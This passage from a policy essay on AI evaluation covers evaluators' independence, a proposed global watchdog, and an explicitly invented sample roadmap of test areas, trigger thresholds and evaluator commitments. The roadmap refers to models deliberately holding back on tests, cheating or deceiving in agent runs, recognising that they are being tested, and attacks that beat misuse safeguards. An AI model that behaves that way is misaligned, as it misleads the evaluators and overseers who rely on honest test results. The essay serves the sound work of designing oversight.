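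- Trust in the testers. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Using several evaluators with different funders would make the results less dependent on any one of them.

In July, Hassabis hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing it in September. In the meantime, large customers and insurers could give evaluators a reason to keep to their dates by accepting only results from a current version of a test.

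### A sample roadmap

The following roadmap is for an invented evaluator, and its dates and percentages are starting points for discussion. The 30 per cent trigger is based on a six-month build and METR's current doubling time.

Illustrative roadmap for AI evaluations, published 1 February 2027

| Test area | Pilot | Counts from | Start a replacement early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software and research tasks | April–May 2027 | 1 June 2027 | The best model reaches 30% of the longest task length the test can measure |
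| Ability to help make biological weapons | April–June 2027 | 1 July 2027 | The best model solves half the tasks, or a model appears to be holding back |
| Safeguards against misuse | May–July 2027 | 1 August 2027 | Three developers' models block 95% of attacks, or a new type of attack beats two of them |
| Cheating and deception by AI agents | June–August 2027 | 1 September 2027 | Three developers' models cheat in under 2% of runs, or models often recognise the test |

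| Step | What the evaluator commits to |
|---|---|
| Announcement | Name new areas at least four months before results count. Publish the scoring rules when the pilot starts. |
| Thresholds | Define danger thresholds by the harm a model could enable. Reset the grades for safeguards and behaviour every six months. |
| Pilot | Give no grades, but report any dangerous ability to the developer and the authorities at once. |
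| Low scores | Treat a model as above the danger threshold if the checks cannot rule out that it held back. |
| Replacement | Start work on the next version after six months at the latest. Keep each version for at least three months and at most 12. Run at least five models on both versions. |
| Date stamp | State the model, tools, safeguards and test version. Let safeguard results expire after six months and others after 12. Repeat a short test after every update. |
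| Tuning checks | Use new, randomly chosen variants in every assessment, and publish any large gap between practice and hidden items. |
| Secrecy | Publish items after retirement, except those that could help someone cause serious harm. |
| Changes to the plan | Within 14 days, publish the old and new requirements, the reason for the change and who asked for it. |
| Review | On 1 February 2028, compare the results with known incidents and failures after release, then add or drop test areas. |
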